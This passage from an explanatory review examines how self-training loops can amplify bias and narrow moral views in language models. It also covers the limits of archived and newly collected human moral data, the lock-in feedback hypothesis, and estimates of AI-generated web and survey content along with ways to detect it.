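| Roe and colleagues, continual preferences | 4 billion | Several | None | Most planted traits grew |
| Proskurina and colleagues, seeded | 0.5 billion | 5 | Openings of biographies | Gender gap grew |
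| Kovač and colleagues, political lean | 1 to 2 billion | 20 | New tweets | Extremes softened, lean sometimes grew or reversed |
| Stroganov | Undisclosed | Up to 101 | No training | Stated values persisted |

Selection explains part of the conflict, because a preference for the newest model pushes the same way every time, while copying a planted trait has no built-in direction. But selection can't explain the gender gap or GPT-2's politics, since neither training loop appears to have used a judge.

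Continual training explains another part of the drift. Under preference training, planted traits grew only when training was continual, and continual training doubled the stereotype score in the seeded biographies. But the gender gap widened even when training restarted each round, so restarting is at best a partial defence.

The evidence that bias grows more readily in small models is weak. The two loops in which copying alone clearly increased bias used very small models, but bias rarely grew in the document experiments, even though they included a Llama model with only 1 billion weights. No study here ran the same loop on small and large models while measuring the same stereotype, so the effect of size is still unknown.

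The measures also differ in what they can detect. A rule that requires a rise of 15 points on a judge's scale will miss slow, steady change. The gender gap, measured on a different scale, rose by only about 6 points, but that was an increase of nearly half. For a moral view that 30% of people hold, a fall of 3 points per round would matter long before it produced a large change on 12 test questions.

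The most important difference may be whether the model already had the trait. Mystical bliss was new to the models that received it, so a model restarted each round had to learn it again from a limited sample. The link between women and nursing was already in the model, so each round could add to it. The political results also fit this explanation, since the models moved towards a common point whatever the senators had written. This is still an inference, because no one has compared a newly introduced trait with an existing one in the same loop.

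If it is right, moral narrowing would behave more like the gender gap than like bliss. These models already differ from people on moral questions, for example by citing autonomy far too often and giving the same verdict almost every time. Restarting each round from the same model would bring those habits back, and training on its own outputs would then reinforce them. Human verdicts and reasons could counteract this, but only if they stay in the part of the data where the habits appear and the training method lets them influence the model.

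## What can an archive of human moral text not do, and is newly collected data better?

Human verdicts may counteract a model's habits, but developers still have to decide whose verdicts to use and how old they can be. An archive keeps the views of particular people at a particular time, so it can't reflect what people have learned since, and it gets more out of date every year. New judgments can reflect it, but many people who supply them now use chatbots, and some of what they submit comes from a model. Text from before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is almost free of that influence.

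### What would a model learn from an old archive?

Replaying an archive preserves how often people gave an answer, whether or not they had good reasons for it. In Gallup polls, Americans' approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. A model that learned the 1958 answers perfectly would express approval 4% of the time if it sampled answers in proportion to their frequency, and never if it always gave the most common answer. Replaying those answers would keep pulling later models back toward the attitudes of 1958.

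Adding new answers helps only gradually. If a fifth of the training data came from 1958 and the rest from 2021, approval would be 76%. With equal numbers of answers from each year, it would be 49%, which describes neither year, and a model that always gives the most common answer would still disapprove every time. The guarantees described earlier for new human data assume that people's views stay the same. When views change, new answers take longer to outweigh a larger archive.

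An archive also reflects who got to record their views. Very few enslaved people could publish their views about slavery, so a collection of eighteenth-century books and laws would greatly over-represent slaveholders and legislators. Recent datasets have a milder version of this problem. ETHICS, for example, draws on three English-speaking countries.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to build models of past moral views. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on text from each century, for a total of 18 models covering nine centuries. When they asked about the relation between God and the king, the 13th-century model's answer was that God is the ultimate ruler and the king is accountable to him, while the 21st-century model's answer was that it depends on the culture and religion.

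These models are a poor guide to what medieval people thought. The 13th-century model also produced text about how "many monarchies" see their kings, which sounds more like an encyclopaedia than a medieval subject. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text, nearly all the historical documents were in English, and another modern model had cleaned them up and put them into modern English. The models for distant centuries differed in worldview but gave very similar answers about moral foundations such as care and loyalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the old text may instead have done little to change a modern model's morals. They acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical values.

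### Should the human judgments be open to revision?

On one view, retained human judgments help protect against a model's errors. When a model's answer differs from them, the answer may be better, or training may have distorted it. The model's own explanation can't show which is true, because the same training produced it. Judgments that people made independently of the model provide an outside check, even if some are wrong, as long as their mistakes differ from the model's.

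The opposing view draws on *reflective equilibrium*, an account of how people justify their principles. The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the basic idea for rules of inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People test a rule against the inferences they accept, and when the two conflict, they give up whichever they are less committed to. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his version, people start with *considered judgments*, which they make calmly, with enough information and without a personal stake. They look for principles that fit these judgments, then revise the principles or the judgments until the two agree.

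Someone in 1958 might have believed that adults should be free to marry whom they choose but disapproved of interracial marriage. To reach reflective equilibrium, that person would have to revise one of those beliefs. Reusing their written disapproval in every training round would keep pushing models back towards a judgment that the person might have abandoned after an hour's thought.

A developer who followed Rawls would still keep an archive, but would give careful judgments more weight and let people overturn old entries. Rawls treated some judgments, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, as provisional fixed points that any theory of justice should fit. He also excluded hasty and self-interested judgments, whereas replay usually includes every vote in the dataset.

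The disagreement is over who may revise moral judgments. For Goodman and Rawls, a person notices a conflict and decides what to give up. In a training loop, a verdict can disappear because a small batch didn't happen to include it, or because a judge preferred confident answers, without anyone having found a reason to reject it. Reflective equilibrium is therefore a good argument for revising the archive but a poor one for letting a model drift away from it. Developers could add people's revised judgments with dates and reasons, keep the old ones for comparison, and train less on any old ones that people have since rejected.

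A more ambitious option is to predict where human values are heading. Qiu and colleagues used their historical models to compare updating a model on each century's preferences with extending past trends into the future. They scored each method out of 45 on how close it came to later values. Under reinforcement learning, the best trend-based method scored 29.5 and the best updating method scored 23.3. Under DPO the order reversed, with 31.3 for the trend-based method and 31.7 for the updating method. The researchers call these results exploratory. They also note that new concepts seem to drive much of moral progress, and extending past trends can't produce a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

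### Can narrowing be moral learning?

Sometimes people disagree less because they have learned something. Two randomly chosen Americans would have disagreed about interracial marriage about 50% of the time in the early 1990s, when opinion was almost evenly divided, and about 11% of the time in 2021. Few people would want that disagreement back. But the figure for 1958 was only about 8%, if we count everyone who did not approve as disapproving. The spread of opinion is almost the same in 1958 and 2021, although the majority had switched from disapproval to approval. A training loop that dropped rare views in 1958 would have dropped approval of interracial marriage, the view that later prevailed.

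Developers could test whether a loop learns or merely amplifies its starting answers by running it from different starting points. A top-answer loop would turn the 1958 answers into unanimous disapproval and the 2021 answers into unanimous approval, so its agreement with the majority in either year would not be evidence of learning. Reaching the same verdict from both starting points would be more informative, but a biased judge could produce the same result, so developers would have to vary the judge as well.

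In another test, researchers could show the model's reasons to people who hold the disappearing view, without naming the source, and check weeks later whether they had changed their minds. A comparison group should read an equally fluent argument for the opposite conclusion, because good writing can persuade people of things that aren't true.

It also matters which disagreements disappear. Learning should mostly remove views that rest on factual mistakes or inconsistency, and leave more disagreement where informed people weigh the same values differently. The near-unanimous verdicts and constant appeals to autonomy that Russo and colleagues found look much more like habit than moral learning.

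### How models could change the people they learn from

Using people to check a model works best when their opinions don't come from models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a feedback loop threatens this independence, because models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from the users they have influenced. The researchers suggest that this could eventually leave a population with false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change, which they call *lock-in*. They cite experiments in which models shifted people's opinions through writing assistance, search and conversation.

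In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. But people treat the report as independent evidence even though it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs and includes them in its next report.

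Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One trip around the loop multiplies this borrowed confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the result is below 1, borrowed confidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements grows only linearly. At 1.1, for example, a hundred trips multiply the early confidence by almost 14,000. Errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh everything people find out later, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the result above 1.

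That threshold looks very low for a chatbot with millions of users, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. Their model also omits fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people. It assumes there is a correct number to find, which fits the factual beliefs behind a moral view better than the moral view itself. In the model, if the AI learned nothing from people it had influenced, λ₁ would be zero and this kind of lock-in could not happen. Training only on text from before chatbots would meet that condition, but the AI would miss everything people learned afterwards.

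The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language, using four questions from the Reddit forum Change My View. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people updated their views. On every question, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One question was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down. The simulated people began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

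Simple averaging would have left them near the middle, so the shift to the extreme probably came from how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises or responds to opinions. The simulated people were also told how much to trust the authority and never received new evidence. The simulation illustrates one way lock-in could happen, but it is weak evidence about how real people would behave.

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree from general to specific, so they could measure how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The site switched to a newer GPT version three times during the period they could study, and each time the trend in the diversity of these concepts turned significantly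 downward.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07). The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else could have changed at the same time, and a user who raises a narrower range of topics hasn't necessarily changed any opinions. The timing also doesn't show that the newer versions had learned from people whom older versions had influenced.

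Even a small influence of models on people's views could matter over many rounds. In the earlier example of one-point drift towards "acceptable", replaying 20% human data limited the excess to 5 points. Suppose developers replace that fixed archive with newly collected verdicts, and people's views move a tenth of the way towards the latest model's each round. The gap between the model and people settles at about 3.3 points, but people's views keep shifting by about a third of a point per round, and the model moves with them. After 100 rounds, both are more than 30 points from where people started.

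A developer who compared each model only with current opinion would see a small, stable gap and might conclude that the human data were working. An old archive would show the shift but not its cause. People might have changed their views because a model influenced them, or because they had good reasons, as with interracial marriage. The one-tenth figure is invented, and real people also argue with chatbots and with each other.

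### How much new "human" data comes from models?

The best estimates of how much new text is AI-generated concern the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly archived English pages from August 2022 to May 2025 and ran an AI detector on them. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Those sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. The researchers found no significant decline in factual accuracy or stylistic variety. For moral data, the loss of varied ideas is probably the more serious problem.

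Estimates for the whole web are lower because much of it predates ChatGPT, but two from 2026 differ threefold for English pages, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the figure a month later at 33% for pages only in English and 24% across all languages. Both teams used the same detector and web archive. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with very little text, added a second detector for English, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share that one detector flagged.

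AI text is also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimated that it appeared on about 6% of pages on US government and university domains and 30% of pages on .com domains. It was more common on the least-connected sites, which include many personal pages and local organisations, than on the most prominent ones. A developer who avoided AI text by favouring institutional sites would lose writing by many of the ordinary people whose moral views the data should represent.

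Developers often pay people for the verdicts and comparisons they use in later training, so the honesty of survey respondents matters too. The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to the 712,930 submissions they made on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The rate had not detectably risen in more than three years.

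That is reassuring, but most of these workers also used other chatbots, which the study did not have data on. In about 55% of the assisted submissions, workers used AI for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference, which is the kind of answer moral datasets need. Of the submissions known to have broken an explicit ban on AI, 60 received a payment decision, and researchers paid for all of them.

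Other platforms may be much worse. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected AI use in under 10% of Prolific responses and over 80% of Mechanical Turk responses. Mechanical Turk workers wrote most of ETHICS, so repeating that project the same way today could produce a largely model-written dataset.

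Estimates of AI use also depend on the question asked. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific respondents said they used AI to write or choose answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports apparent AI involvement in up to 45% of submissions at one laboratory.

The effect of AI-assisted answers on a moral dataset would range from trivial to severe, depending on their share. Suppose 30% of people call an act wrong, and every AI-assisted answer gives the majority verdict instead. The recorded minority falls to 29.7% if 1% of the answers are AI-assisted, and to 6% if 80% are.

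### What can developers verify?

| Safeguard | What it can verify | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Dated archive | That the text existed before chatbots | Whether people still hold these views, and whose views are missing |
| Provenance record | Where a text came from and how it has changed since | Whether the person copied it from a chatbot |
| Detection software | Roughly how much of a large collection models wrote | Who wrote a particular short answer |
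| Supervised collection | That a person answered without a chatbot | Whether earlier chatbot use shaped the answer |

An archive's date is the strongest evidence that people wrote the text, as long as the date is reliable. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), for example, uses survey answers from before 2020 as its examples of human writing. But in a study by Bestvater and colleagues, Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of web pages. A copy that a library or web archive saved before 2022 is better evidence than a date that the page's owner can edit.

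For new text, Dolezal and colleagues favour cryptographic records of human origin over trying to detect AI writing afterwards. These records would let developers keep human and model-written data separate, but they would still depend on people being honest when they first submit text, since someone could paste a chatbot's verdict into a form and sign it as their own.

When nobody recorded whether a person or a model wrote a text, the fallback is to try to detect model outputs. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections by comparing their vocabulary, rare phrases and predictability with those of text from before generative AI. Its tests were small and covered only English. No method of this kind could identify the author of a one-word verdict such as "wrong", because the word is the same whether a person or a model writes it.

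When AI use is rare, many of the responses that even a good detector flags are genuine. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that the company's check for AI help with open-ended answers wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine responses. If 1% of 10,000 responses were AI-assisted, a check that caught all 100 would also flag about 59 genuine ones, so more than a third of the flagged responses would be genuine. If the check flags unusual human answers more often, removing flagged responses could also remove minority views. The check also doesn't cover multiple-choice answers. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, about half of the assisted submissions included fixed-format answers, such as choices or ratings.

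Supervising people while they answer would cover both formats. Cheaper measures can also help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use when they asked Prolific respondents not to use it, but blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. Vetting workers across many studies may be more efficient, since 5% of workers in the Prolific study accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

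Developers cannot determine through any form of supervision whether a person's sincere opinion came from an earlier conversation with a chatbot. Measuring that influence would take a randomised trial, and Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes what a chatbot shows to some users but not others. Developers could ask both groups the questions from an old archive, in their original wording, and compare the answers with the archive to see which verdicts had changed. Comparing the two groups would then show how much of the change came from the chatbot.
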